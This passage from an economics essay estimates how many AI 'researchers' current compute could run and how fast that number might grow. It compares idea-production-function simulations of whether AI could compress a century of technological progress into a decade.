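Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), of the research group Epoch AI, work through most of these steps for one company in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* They estimate that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and used 44 percent of it to run models. That share could perform about 10^25 arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so OpenAI could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. An estimate from ChatGPT's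 traffic falls in the same range. About 4 billion messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for business customers, comes to 20 trillion tokens. Combining the two methods gives a median estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day.

Tokens can be converted into workers using the speed of human thought. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, so OpenAI's output would equal that of 80 million workers. But a model may need more text than a person to do the same job. On software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. By that measure, OpenAI's output would equal that of 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Denain and colleagues combine the two approaches and get a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

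An older method divides computing power by that of a human brain. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, OpenAI's chips equal only about 100,000 people. The token method seems better because it uses measurements of models doing actual tasks, while the brain's computing power is very uncertain. *Compute as People*, a blog post by caseymilkweed, estimates that an H100 does an hour of expert work in half an hour. At that rate, OpenAI's chips running day and night would do the work of about 3 million people working eight-hour days, which is well within the interval.

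The share of inference compute that goes to research is harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists no data on how much AI developers spend on inference for their own research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has started to report how it allocates computing power, but one company's AI research is a small part of world science.

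The last two adjustments are for failed work and lower-quality work. If a model succeeds half the time and a quick test exposes the failures, each finished task takes twice as many tokens on average. If a person has to check every result, failures also use up human time. The adjustment for quality depends on whether a finished analysis is as useful as a human researcher's.

Even then, the count applies only to tasks that models can do. Denain and colleagues stress that OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees, because people can do many things that current models cannot, however much computing power they use.

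### A worked example

More recent figures allow a rough world estimate. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text Nvidia's Blackwell chips could produce if all 3.4 million in existence at the end of 2025 ran Kimi K2.6, a leading open model. The output depends on how much the model reads. If it reads 25,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes, which is typical of some agents, the chips could write 6 billion tokens a second.

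| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text from all Blackwell chips | 6 billion tokens a second | 518 trillion tokens a day |
| Share used for research | 1 percent | 5.2 trillion tokens a day |
| Text per hour of human work | 300,000 tokens (2.4 million per workday) | 2.2 million researchers |
| Success rate | 50 percent | 1.1 million |
| Quality | half as useful as a person's work | 540,000 |

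The result equals 5 percent of the world's 10.7 million human researchers. The 300,000-token figure is near the middle of GPT-5's range on a logarithmic scale. Applying it to Kimi assumes the two models need similar amounts of text. The research share, success rate and quality are illustrative guesses.

There is some basis for assuming that all Blackwell chips, and no others, are used for inference. Blackwell chips make up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power, which is close to the 44 percent of its own computing power that OpenAI used to run models.

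The conversion also omits two factors that roughly cancel out. People take weekends and holidays, so a model that does eight hours of work every day does as much as about 1.6 people who each work 1,800 hours a year. But AI services need spare capacity for busy periods. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a 01.me blog post that counts 6.8 million AI workers in all occupations, assumes that cloud services use only half of their capacity.

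The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Unfavorable value | Result | Favorable value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share used for research | 0.1 percent | 54,000 | 10 percent | 5.4 million |
| Reading per 1,000 tokens written | 128,000 tokens | 45,000 | 8,000 tokens | 1.8 million |
| Text per hour of human work | 1 million tokens | 160,000 | 30,000 tokens | 5.4 million |
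| Quality | a tenth of a person's | 110,000 | equal to a person's | 1.1 million |
| Success rate | 25 percent | 270,000 | 100 percent | 1.1 million |

The share of computing power used for research matters most, because it could plausibly vary a hundredfold. The chips' owners largely choose this share. If they used these chips only for research, the example would give 54 million AI researchers, five times the number of human researchers.

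The number of tokens used per hour of work could matter as much if AI agents take on longer projects. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests tracking whether AI systems can keep to the low millions or low tens of millions of tokens per human workday. The example uses a figure near the bottom of that range. At 24 million tokens a workday, it would give only 54,000 researchers.

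These figures describe what the chips could do, and actual use is much lower. Epoch AI cites an estimate that all providers process about 5 billion tokens a second, most of which is text that models read. If one token in nine is output, the ratio Epoch AI assumes for Google, models write about 560 million tokens a second. The same steps convert this to 50,000 AI researchers, or 0.5 percent of the human research workforce.

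### The 25-fold growth estimate

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates how fast the number of AI researchers could grow. The cost of running a model of fixed ability falls about tenfold a year, and inference compute grows about 2.5-fold a year. If developers use both gains to run more copies, and the share used for research stays the same, the number grows 25-fold a year.

The tenfold figure comes from prices. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5. Less than three years later, a model that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, cost about $0.04, a 500-fold drop. The 2.5-fold figure is based mainly on the revenue of AI companies and the total computing power of Nvidia chips in use, which had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019.

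If AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, it doubles every 2.6 months. Human research effort grows 4 percent a year, so it doubles every 18 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI's growth as 600 times faster, because 2,400 percent is 600 times 4 percent. Measured by doubling time, it is about 80 times faster, and this ratio is a better guide to how soon AI research effort would overtake human effort.

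Falling prices probably overstate the gain in efficiency, because prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower profits. The growth in inference compute already includes better chips, so they shouldn't be counted again here. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that computing power per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year. Dividing the tenfold price decline by 1.35 leaves a 7.4-fold decline.

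Their other argument for the tenfold figure starts from effective training compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by gains from better algorithms. Effective training compute grows more than tenfold a year, and they assume that each doubling roughly halves the cost of running a model. But a footnote to the essay derives a less favorable rule for language models, in which halving the running cost takes a fourfold increase in effective training compute. Under that rule, tenfold annual growth would make models only about 3.2 times cheaper to run each year.

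Recent data support the lower figure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that the computing power needed for a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell by a factor of 3.2 a year, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The 90 percent interval is 1.5 to 6.8. The estimate comes from a small set of open models over about a year and a half, so it may not apply to the best closed models.

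The other input now looks too low. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size is growing 3.4-fold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites growth of 3.3-fold a year for all AI chips.

| Source of the inputs | Yearly gain in running efficiency | Yearly growth in inference compute | Yearly growth in AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | 10 | 2.5 | 25 |
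| 2026 data, central estimate | 3.2 | 3.4 | 11 |
| 2026 data, low efficiency | 1.5 | 3.4 | 5 |
| 2026 data, high efficiency | 6.8 | 3.4 | 23 |

Growth of about 11-fold therefore seems a better central estimate than 25-fold, though 25-fold is only just outside the range.

Anthropic's recent disclosures are a reason not to dismiss faster efficiency gains. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that training most of the company's 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 operations. That is less than five times the roughly 2 × 10^25 operations used for GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022. Training compute would have grown about 400-fold over those four years at the 4.5-fold yearly rate that MacAskill and Moorhouse assume.

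Better algorithms seem to have made up much of the difference. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish credits them with a large part of recent gains, according to a Chinese news report by IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In the same report, Anthropic says that most of this year's Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, but a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum thread, points out that "most" may not include the largest models. Training efficiency also differs from running efficiency. If an algorithm makes a model more able by having it write more text before answering, the same chips can run fewer copies.

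### Growth and the starting level

Rapid growth does not mean that AI already does much research. Parity is the point at which AI research effort equals that of all human researchers, so that AI contributes as much as doubling their number would. The time it takes to get there depends on both the starting level and the growth rate:

years to parity = ln(human effort / AI effort) / ln(yearly growth factor of AI effort / yearly growth factor of human effort)

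The table assumes human effort grows by 4 percent a year. New chips alone would increase AI effort about threefold if models stopped getting cheaper to run.

| AI effort today, as a share of human effort | 3-fold growth | 11-fold growth | 25-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 8.7 years | 3.9 years | 2.9 years |
| 0.1% | 6.5 years | 2.9 years | 2.2 years |
| 1% | 4.3 years | 2.0 years | 1.4 years |
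| 5% | 2.8 years | 1.3 years | 0.9 years |

Starting from 0.1 percent, parity takes about two years at 25-fold annual growth and a little over six at threefold annual growth. If the true starting level is ten times lower, parity comes about nine months later in the first case and more than two years later in the second, so the starting level matters more when growth is slow. A higher research share would also bring parity sooner, but the gain is limited because the share cannot exceed 100 percent.

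Exponential growth from a low base would have little visible effect at first. If AI research effort started at 0.1 percent of human effort and grew 25-fold each year, the combined effort of humans and AI would rise by 6 percent in the first year, compared with 4 percent from humans alone. It would rise by 60 percent in the second year and almost tenfold in the third. A small contribution from AI today is therefore weak evidence that AI won't make a large one soon.

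Steady progress is a much easier requirement to meet. If the number of human researchers grew by 1 percent a year, AI research effort would need to equal human effort only after about 23 years to hold TFP growth at 1.25 percent a year. AI effort that started at 0.1 percent of human effort and tripled every year would overtake the amount needed in less than five years. All of these dates assume that AI effort keeps growing at the same rate, which depends on the supply of chips and electricity, and that each new copy adds as much as the last.

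### Do copies add up?

MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that AI research effort grows in line with the number of AI researchers, but acknowledge that others may disagree. One reason to disagree is that identical copies of an AI may repeat one another's ideas more often than people do. If a thousand copies looked for a promising experiment, many might propose the same one.

The duplication parameter λ already accounts for how much human researchers repeat one another's work. If AI models repeat one another no more often than people do, also reducing their number would count the same repetition twice. The estimate of AI research effort should be reduced only for repetition beyond the human level.

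That reduction could still be large. Suppose a hundred times as many copies do the work of only ten times as many human researchers. Then 25-fold growth in the number of copies produces only fivefold growth in AI research effort, and reaching parity from 0.1 percent takes 4.4 years instead of 2.2. Developers could limit repetition by assigning copies to different problems, giving them different information or training them in different specialties. This central coordination is easier with AI models than with independent human scientists, but it works only if someone can think of enough different problems worth assigning.

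Another objection is that many weak researchers may not match one strong researcher. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If research effort can simply be added up across people, a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same doubt applies to copies of a mediocre model.

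Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research that a unit of computing power produces on those tasks. Better efficiency has the same effect as adding more AI researchers who can do only the tasks the model can already do. For example, a laboratory with a million AI assistants that can run statistical tests but cannot choose a good question still needs people to choose the questions.

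This approach doesn't entirely remove the problem, because within a single task Tadepalli still treats doing the work better as equivalent to doing more of it. That is reasonable for fixing bugs, where twenty adequate repairs are about as useful as a few elegant ones, but less reasonable for finding a proof, since a thousand failed attempts may be worth nothing.

The headcount in the worked example should therefore be read as an amount of work on tasks that models already do well. It is probably too high as a measure of research as a whole if the models are less able than good scientists.

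### More able and faster models

The 25-fold estimate assumes that developers use all their gains to run more copies of equally able models. They could instead run fewer, more able models, which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect to be the better use in many cases. Human researchers differ little in brain size or years of education, yet in some fields the best are hundreds of times more productive than their colleagues. If a modest increase in a model's ability had a similarly large effect on its productivity, counting copies would understate the growth of AI research effort.

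The reply to Tadepalli's objection uses a chess game as an example. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player, beat a team representing the rest of the world. Four world-class players suggested the team's moves, and tens of thousands of people analyzed the suggestions and voted. The game supports the objection as much as the reply. If ability matters more than numbers, a headcount overstates AI research effort while models are weaker than the best scientists, and understates it once the models are stronger.

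METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Since 2023 the time horizon of leading models has doubled every 131 days. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work that only people could do before. The estimate ranges from 30 to 73 percent under other plausible assumptions about how research time divides between short and long tasks.

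On a task that models cannot do, the number of AI researchers is zero, however many chips there are. Once a model can do the task, the number can jump to whatever the available chips support. AI research effort may therefore grow in sudden steps, which a steady yearly multiple would not show.

Developers can also use computing power to let each copy of a model think longer, but if each copy thinks ten times as long, they can run only a tenth as many. By one estimate that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, using somewhat more than ten times as much computing power to run a model can replace a tenfold increase in training.

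Developers can also choose how fast each copy runs. Epoch AI assumes that each user receives at least 35 tokens a second. At that rate, a model takes 2.4 hours to write the 300,000 tokens that stand for an hour of human work in the example, so it is slower than a person. Serving more users at once makes better use of the chips, but beyond a certain number it only slows everyone down. A developer could run fewer copies at higher speed, which would suit research in which each step depends on the one before, since extra copies cannot start the second step until the first is finished.

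Some of what AI does can't sensibly be converted into a number of human researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that an AI model could spend the equivalent of a million years studying a branch of mathematics that is only five years old. No group of people could do that, because each person would have to start from the beginning, and none would live long enough to learn more than a fraction of what the model could.

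AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is an existing example. It has predicted more than 200 million structures. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that matching one year of its output by experiment would take 300 billion hours of research, or about 150 million people working for a year, which is fourteen times the world's research workforce. But nobody would have hired those people, because most of the structures were not worth the cost of an experiment. Experiments also show details that AlphaFold's predictions leave out, including some that are essential for designing drugs. Adding 150 million researchers to the world total to account for AlphaFold would therefore greatly exaggerate its value to science.

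## What do simulations with AI as extra researchers predict?

Researchers can also use the idea production function to forecast progress if AI research effort grows far faster than the human workforce ever has. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect more than a century of technological progress within a decade. Three economists using similar values of λ and β conclude that growth will mostly follow population and that an AI-driven explosion is not imminent. The two groups reach different forecasts mainly because they assume very different rates of AI growth.

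### A century of progress in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, so TFP normally grows by 1.25 percent a year and reaches about 3.5 times its starting level after a century. For the same rise to happen in ten years, TFP has to grow by 12.5 percent a year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse begin with a sudden jump in research effort. The earlier formula, m^(1/λ), gives its size for a tenfold speed-up:

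immediate jump = 10^(1/0.75) = 21.5

To keep up the new pace, research effort then has to grow ten times as fast as before, or 40 percent a year. Over the decade, this gives

21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620

The 620-fold increase averages 90 percent a year. However, 1.4^10 compounds growth once a year, while the growth rates in the idea production function compound continuously. Continuous growth of 40 percent multiplies research effort by e^4, or 55, over ten years, instead of by 29:

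21.5 × e^4 ≈ 1,180

A 1,180-fold increase averages slightly more than one doubling a year, which is close to the annual growth of about 100 percent that MacAskill and Moorhouse report from a numerical calculation.

Research effort would probably not jump 21-fold overnight. If it grows smoothly from today's level instead, it must grow 2.2-fold a year, or about 2,700-fold over the decade, according to the exact solution of the equation. The total is higher than 21-fold because most of the researchers arrive late and have little time to contribute. Doubling every year would produce about 81 years of progress.

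These results do not depend on β. A higher β makes progress harder for AI researchers, but it also lowers the normal rate of progress, so a century's worth of progress is a smaller advance. The two effects cancel exactly if the economy starts on a steady path with research effort growing by 4 percent a year. The wide disagreement over β therefore affects how far technology would advance, but not whether AI could deliver a century of progress in a decade.

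### How much AI growth the forecast assumes

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this requirement with a conservative scenario for the decade after parity, in which developers can no longer increase training compute and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Each year, inference compute still doubles and algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient, so research effort grows fivefold. By the end of the decade, it is about ten million times its starting level.

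They report that technology would rise about 50-fold, equal to more than 300 years of progress at the old rate. The exact solution gives a 33-fold rise, or about 280 years of progress. A simulation in yearly steps gives about 49-fold if it uses the research effort at the end of each year, which may explain the difference. In the exact solution, the first 100 years' worth of progress takes about five and a half years.

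The table applies the exact solution to other growth rates. Each row starts from today's research effort, as their calculation does, and leaves out any progress from AI before parity.

| Yearly growth of research effort | Research effort after ten years | Rise in TFP | Years of progress at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1,000 times | 2.8-fold | 81 |
| 2.2-fold | 2,700 times | 3.5-fold | 100 |
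| 3-fold | 59,000 times | 7.8-fold | 160 |
| 5-fold | 10 million times | 33-fold | 280 |
| 11-fold | 26 billion times | 330-fold | 460 |
| 25-fold | 95 trillion times | 3,800-fold | 660 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that AI could still produce a century of progress in a decade if its capabilities grew somewhat less than half as fast as in the conservative scenario. With half as many doublings, research effort would rise about 3,200-fold, which gives 103 years of progress. If research effort starts from today's level, growth could therefore be only slightly slower than half the conservative rate before progress fell below a century.

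The result also depends on λ. Fivefold growth gives about 175 years of progress with λ = 0.4, the bottom of Davidson's range, and about 310 years with λ = 1.

MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase in research effort from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and equipment. They compare this with a conservative projection of ten billion-fold growth, but their table for that scenario gives ten million-fold, which is still 1,000 times the requirement.

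*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that a significant fraction of AI systems, not necessarily most, do research. Its scenario starts with perhaps 100,000 expert-level AI researchers. The decade begins soon after parity, though MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the faster progress could be delayed by a few years.

The lower rows of the table should not be taken literally. Bloom and colleagues' data cover a 23-fold rise in research effort, and we have no evidence that λ would stay the same through a ten-million-fold rise. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this problem in a footnote.

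### What if extra researchers help less and less?

A fixed λ of 0.75 means that every tenfold increase in researchers speeds up progress 5.6-fold, however many are already at work. This may overstate the benefit, because a fast-growing AI workforce might first take on the research that is easiest to divide among many workers. The remaining research would depend increasingly on experiments that must be done in sequence, until additional researchers had almost nothing useful to do.

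MacAskill and Moorhouse credit the economist Phil Trammell with an alternative equation for this case:

growth rate of A = θ × ln(S)

Here θ is a constant, and β is absent, so ideas do not get harder to find. They choose the units of S so that a small increase in researchers has the same effect today as under λ = 0.75. This lets us write the equation as

speed-up = 1 + 0.75 × ln(increase in researchers)

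The two equations give similar results for small increases but very different results for large ones. The table shows the immediate speed-up, before further discoveries make ideas harder to find.

| Increase in researchers | Speed-up with λ = 0.75 | Speed-up with logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 10-fold | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| 100-fold | 32 | 4.5 |
| 1,000-fold | 180 | 6.2 |
| 10 million-fold | 180,000 | 13 |

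With logarithmic returns, ten million times as many researchers would raise TFP growth from 1.5 percent, the starting rate in a footnote by MacAskill and Moorhouse, to 19.6 percent. They note that this is somewhat more than ten times the starting rate, but that it is no longer clear a century's progress would happen in a decade, especially once ideas get harder to find again.

If research effort grows fivefold each year, progress becomes ten times as fast after seven and a half years and 13 times as fast only at the end of the decade. The average speed-up over the decade is about sevenfold, which gives about 70 years of progress, less than the final speed-up suggests.

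Putting β = 2.4 back into the equation reduces this to about 38 years of progress. At the end of the decade, TFP would be growing by about 5 percent a year, four times the old rate. Faster AI growth helps surprisingly little. Even if research effort grew 25-fold a year, the decade would bring about 53 years of progress.

The logarithmic equation can't be right for all levels of research effort, however. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's choice of units, it gives zero progress when effort is about a quarter of today's. US effort was at that level roughly three decades ago, when technology was clearly advancing. The equation is therefore better as a guess about very large increases in effort than as a general description of research. Nobody has data that could show whether returns to a millionfold increase look more like the middle column of the table or the last one.

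### Three ways of adding AI to the equation

Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, ask whether AI could cause explosive growth, which they define as world output growing by at least 30 percent a year. They object that earlier models treat AI as a tool that makes research more efficient but have no equation for how AI itself improves. They propose three models and simulate the last two with US data.

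In the first model, AI raises λ because it can test many possibilities in parallel and eliminate dead ends early, so researchers get in one another's way less. Each tenfold improvement in AI adds the same amount to λ. If the number of researchers also grows, technology grows faster and faster without limit, but if the number shrinks, growth collapses. Almeida and colleagues give no numerical forecast for this model and take it mainly as a reason to model AI progress explicitly.

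In the second model, AI multiplies the output of human researchers. If AI becomes twice as good, each researcher counts as two. AI has an idea production function of its own, and other technology makes AI researchers more productive in return. On a steady path, the two growth rates satisfy

growth of technology = (λ / β) × (growth of AI + growth of researchers)

growth of AI = (λ / β for AI) × (growth of technology + growth of researchers)

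Almeida and colleagues set λ at 0.8 in both equations, β at 3.1 for ordinary technology and β at 0.4 for AI. If the number of human researchers grows by 1 percent a year, AI improves by 5.2 percent a year and ordinary technology by 1.6 percent.

Their conclusion sounds more pessimistic than this result. Without AI, the same parameters give technology growth of only 0.26 percent a year, close to the figure Jones derives for an economy whose research share has stopped rising. In their model, AI therefore makes long-run growth six times as fast. That would roughly sustain today's rate of progress, though it is far short of an explosion.

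The other scenarios for this model vary population growth and β. If β is negative for AI, so that each improvement in AI makes the next easier, growth can explode even while the population shrinks. The same happens if β is negative for both AI and other technology. Almeida and colleagues think these parameter values are unlikely.

Under Census Bureau projections of the US population for the rest of the century, the model's long-run growth rate of ordinary technology falls from 0.8 percent a year to slightly below zero as population growth declines. The long-run rate for a given year is the rate at which the economy would eventually settle if population growth stayed at that year's level.

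In the simulation, AI instead improves explosively for around ten years and then slows down. At the end, ordinary technology is still growing by 2.6 percent a year, about twice today's TFP growth, and AI by 9 percent. A second set of parameters, with λ at only 0.1, produces a smaller but longer burst.

In the third model, AI helps researchers find and combine existing knowledge, which lowers β. The more advanced AI is relative to other technology, the less each discovery adds to the difficulty of the next. If AI gets far enough ahead, β reaches zero and the economy behaves as in Romer's case. The simulated growth rates again overshoot and then fall back. Almeida and colleagues conclude that explosive growth could occur only briefly.

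*Will artificial intelligence cause an economic growth explosion*, a short essay on the OECD's AI policy site, draws the stronger conclusion from this work that stagnation with AI is quite possible. This conclusion depends heavily on what happens to population and on calculations that contain several mistakes.

### The alleged error

MacAskill and Moorhouse dismiss this work in a footnote, objecting that it mostly models AI that cannot substitute for human researchers. Almeida and colleagues do dismiss artificial general intelligence, which could replace all human labor, as science fiction. MacAskill and Moorhouse also say the paper makes a calculation error but do not identify it, and at least three errors are visible in the paper.

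The most striking discrepancy is in the third model. Almeida and colleagues report long-run growth of close to 15 percent a year at the start of the century, falling to nearly −3 percent. With their stated inputs, their formula gives 0.0015 percent at the start, ten thousand times less. The formula also appears to be wrong. On a steady path, AI and other technology must grow at the same rate, and the equation for AI sets that rate at λ divided by the β for AI, multiplied by the growth rate of the number of researchers. With λ = 0.1, a β for AI of 0.14 and the number of researchers growing by 0.5 percent a year, this gives growth of about 0.4 percent a year.

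Another mistake is a scenario for the second model in which technology declines by 1.6 percent a year as the number of researchers falls by 1 percent a year. Technology can't decline in this model because the right side of the idea production function is always positive. Growth would instead fade toward zero, leaving the level of technology near a ceiling, as in Jones's analysis of a falling population.

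The first model has an algebraic error. When the number of researchers is constant, the published solution implies that technology grows faster if ideas are harder to find. Almeida and colleagues seem to have swapped the growth rates of AI and ordinary technology in the line before that solution. In the corrected formula, technology grows faster when AI improves faster or ideas are easier to find.

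Fixing these mistakes would not produce a growth explosion. Correcting the third model removes its highest growth rate, and correcting the scenario with a falling population only changes the result from decline to stagnation. The choice of parameters in the second model matters more than these corrections.

Almeida and colleagues take their β of 3.1 from Bloom and colleagues, who estimated it assuming λ = 1. Combining it with a λ of 0.8 makes research look less productive than the data imply. Almeida and colleagues also attribute the β of 0.4 for AI to data on semiconductors. Bloom and colleagues' main estimate for semiconductors is 0.2, though their data for Intel alone give about 0.4.

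The next table shows new solutions of the second model, with β/λ set to 3.1 for ordinary technology and to several values for AI. The number of human researchers again grows by 1 percent a year.

| Basis for the AI estimate | β/λ for AI | Long-run growth of other technology |
|---|---|---|
| Chip industry | 0.2 | no steady rate; growth explodes |
| Intel alone | 0.4 | 5.8% a year |
| Software, low estimate | 0.5 | 2.7% a year |
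| Software, central estimate | 0.8 | 1.2% a year |
| Software, high estimate | 1.0 | 1.0% a year |

An explosion occurs when β/λ for AI is below about 0.32. The estimate for chips is below that threshold, so an explosion in this model does not require a negative β. But AI algorithms are software, and the estimates for software are higher. The central software estimate gives almost exactly today's rate of technology growth, which supports the cautious conclusion better than it supports the calculations behind it.

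*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, describes a related feedback loop in which developers use AI models to build better ones, which then speed up technological progress elsewhere. The second model includes a version of this loop but leaves out growth in the number of chips. In that model, AI can improve only through better ideas, and every new idea needs human researchers.

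### Two newer simulations

Tritsaris (2025), in *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth*, adds AI to the production of knowledge as a separate input that works without human supervision. The equation for this autonomous research also includes a cost that rises as knowledge accumulates, because people have to check ideas, build prototypes and meet regulatory requirements:

new knowledge per year = ζ × AI^0.4 × researchers^0.4 × knowledge^0.5 − κ × knowledge^2

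The constant ζ sets the productivity of research, and κ sets the cost of validation. In the notation used here, the simulations' baseline exponents are λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5.

Simulated knowledge grows rapidly at first and then slows. With these exponents, validation costs rise faster than the output of new ideas, so the stock of knowledge approaches a ceiling. A tenfold increase in AI raises the ceiling by about 85 percent. Without validation costs there is no ceiling, but growth still slows toward zero.

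Growth stops because Tritsaris holds both AI and the number of researchers constant, reasoning that AI has not yet had widespread economic effects. This is like the earlier case of a one-off addition of researchers, but with the added work of validation. If AI grew fivefold a year in the same equation, the ceiling on knowledge would rise by 54 percent a year, and knowledge would eventually grow at that rate. Validation slows growth in this model but can't stop it while AI keeps growing.

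The simulations use exponents chosen from ranges in the literature, and most focus on wages and labor's share of income. They are therefore useful for illustrating how growth might fade, but are weak evidence that it will.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) also predicts a slowdown, but through a different mechanism. In its model, researchers make discoveries by combining existing ideas and choose how far apart those ideas are. AI performs a growing share of research tasks at a fifth of the cost of human labor. Cheaper research attracts more firms, and AI makes ideas easier to combine.

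But researchers also choose to combine ideas that are closer together. In one simulation, automating more than a certain share of tasks slows the growth of knowledge, because the additional research no longer makes up for the smaller distance between ideas. More research can then mean less progress, which is impossible in the standard equation when λ is positive. The mechanism is plausible, but a numerical example does not show where the turning point would be in practice.

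### Why the forecasts disagree

The table compares the simulations. It uses the exact solution for MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario and corrected long-run growth for Almeida and colleagues' third model.

| Simulation | What AI does | λ | β | Growth of AI or research effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, conservative | Adds researchers | 0.75 | 2.4 | Research effort grows 5-fold a year | 280 years of progress in ten |
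| The same, logarithmic returns | Adds researchers | 0.75 at first, then falling | 0 | Research effort grows 5-fold a year | 70 years of progress in ten |
| The same, with ideas getting harder to find | Adds researchers | 0.75 at first, then falling | 2.4 | Research effort grows 5-fold a year | 38 years of progress in ten |
| Almeida and colleagues, first model | Raises λ | Rises with AI | Above 0 | AI grows at a constant rate | Explosion or collapse, depending on population |
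| Almeida and colleagues, second model | Multiplies researchers' output | 0.8 | 3.1 (AI: 0.4) | AI grows 5.2% a year | Technology grows 1.6% a year |
| Almeida and colleagues, third model | Lowers β | 0.1 | Falls with AI (AI: 0.14) | AI grows 0.4% a year | Technology grows 0.4% a year |
| Tritsaris | Multiplies researchers' output | 0.4 | 0.5, plus validation costs | None | Growth fades to zero |
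| *Bridging Distant Ideas* | Makes research cheaper | – | – | Share of automated tasks rises | Growth slows beyond some share |

MacAskill and Moorhouse's model differs most from Almeida and colleagues' second model in the growth of AI. One can check this by swapping their assumptions. The table below gives the rate at which TFP would eventually grow.

| Parameters | AI improves 5.2% a year, human researchers grow 1% | Research effort grows 5-fold a year |
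|---|---|---|
| Almeida and colleagues (λ = 0.8, β = 3.1) | 1.6% a year | 51% a year |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse (λ = 0.75, β = 2.4) | 1.9% a year | 65% a year |

Switching the parameters changes the result by about a quarter, while switching the growth rate of AI changes it more than 30-fold. Whether AI adds researchers or multiplies the output of existing ones makes little difference, because once AI is growing quickly, research effort grows about as fast as AI in both cases.

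Growth of 5.2 percent a year is hard to reconcile with recent trends. By the estimates given earlier, algorithmic efficiency in training alone triples every year, and the number of AI chips grows at a similar pace. Almeida and colleagues describe a distant future in which those trends have ended and AI improves only as fast as human researchers discover new algorithms. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a decade in which part of the current expansion continues, so the two accounts could both be right about different periods.

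A boom shorter than ten years would still speed up progress. If research effort grows fivefold a year for three years and then stays constant, the decade yields about 76 years of progress with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, because effort remains at 125 times today's level for the last seven years. With logarithmic returns and the same β, the decade yields about 27 years of progress, compared with 38 if the boom lasts all ten years. The length of the boom therefore matters much less with logarithmic returns than with λ = 0.75.

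## What if experiments, equipment or human tasks hold research back?

The simulations that add AI researchers count each one as a person plus everything that person uses, because the historical measure of research effort includes spending on equipment and laboratories. An extra copy of an AI model doesn't come with equipment or a laboratory, and AI may be unable to do some of the work no matter how many copies run.

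### If thinking can stand in for experiments

The mildest way to add this limit is to split research effort into cognitive work (C), done by people or AI, and physical inputs (E), such as experiments and equipment:

S = C^0.7 × E^0.3

Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. If laboratories spend their budgets efficiently, each exponent equals that input's share of spending. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones puts labor's share of R&D spending at about two-thirds in the United States and the OECD, so 0.7 is a reasonable weight for cognitive work.

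If E stays fixed, cognitive work has to rise by more than research effort does:

increase in cognitive work = (increase in research effort)^(1/0.7)

With these bottlenecks, a tenfold speed-up requires an 80-fold jump in cognitive work, rather than the 21.5-fold jump in research effort needed without them (both with λ = 0.75). After that jump, cognitive work has to grow by 57 percent a year instead of 40 percent.

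Achieving a century of progress in a decade takes a 1,180-fold increase in research effort, or a 24,000-fold increase in cognitive work once the formula allows for experiments and equipment. The formula also raises MacAskill and Moorhouse's lower figure of 620 to about 10,000, which matches their estimate with the same allowance. If cognitive work grows fivefold a year, as in their conservative scenario, and physical inputs don't grow, the decade still brings about 170 years of progress, compared with 280 when cognitive work is the only input.

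Maintaining today's rate of progress gets only slightly harder. If physical inputs grow by 2 percent a year, cognitive work has to grow by 4.9 percent a year instead of 4.

These results are mild because a Cobb-Douglas function puts no upper limit on output. It implies that a thousand times as much thinking in the same laboratories would produce 126 times as much research. That might be true where a simulation can replace an experiment, but it is hard to believe in a field where researchers learn mainly by observing patients.

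### The ceiling on research with unlimited AI

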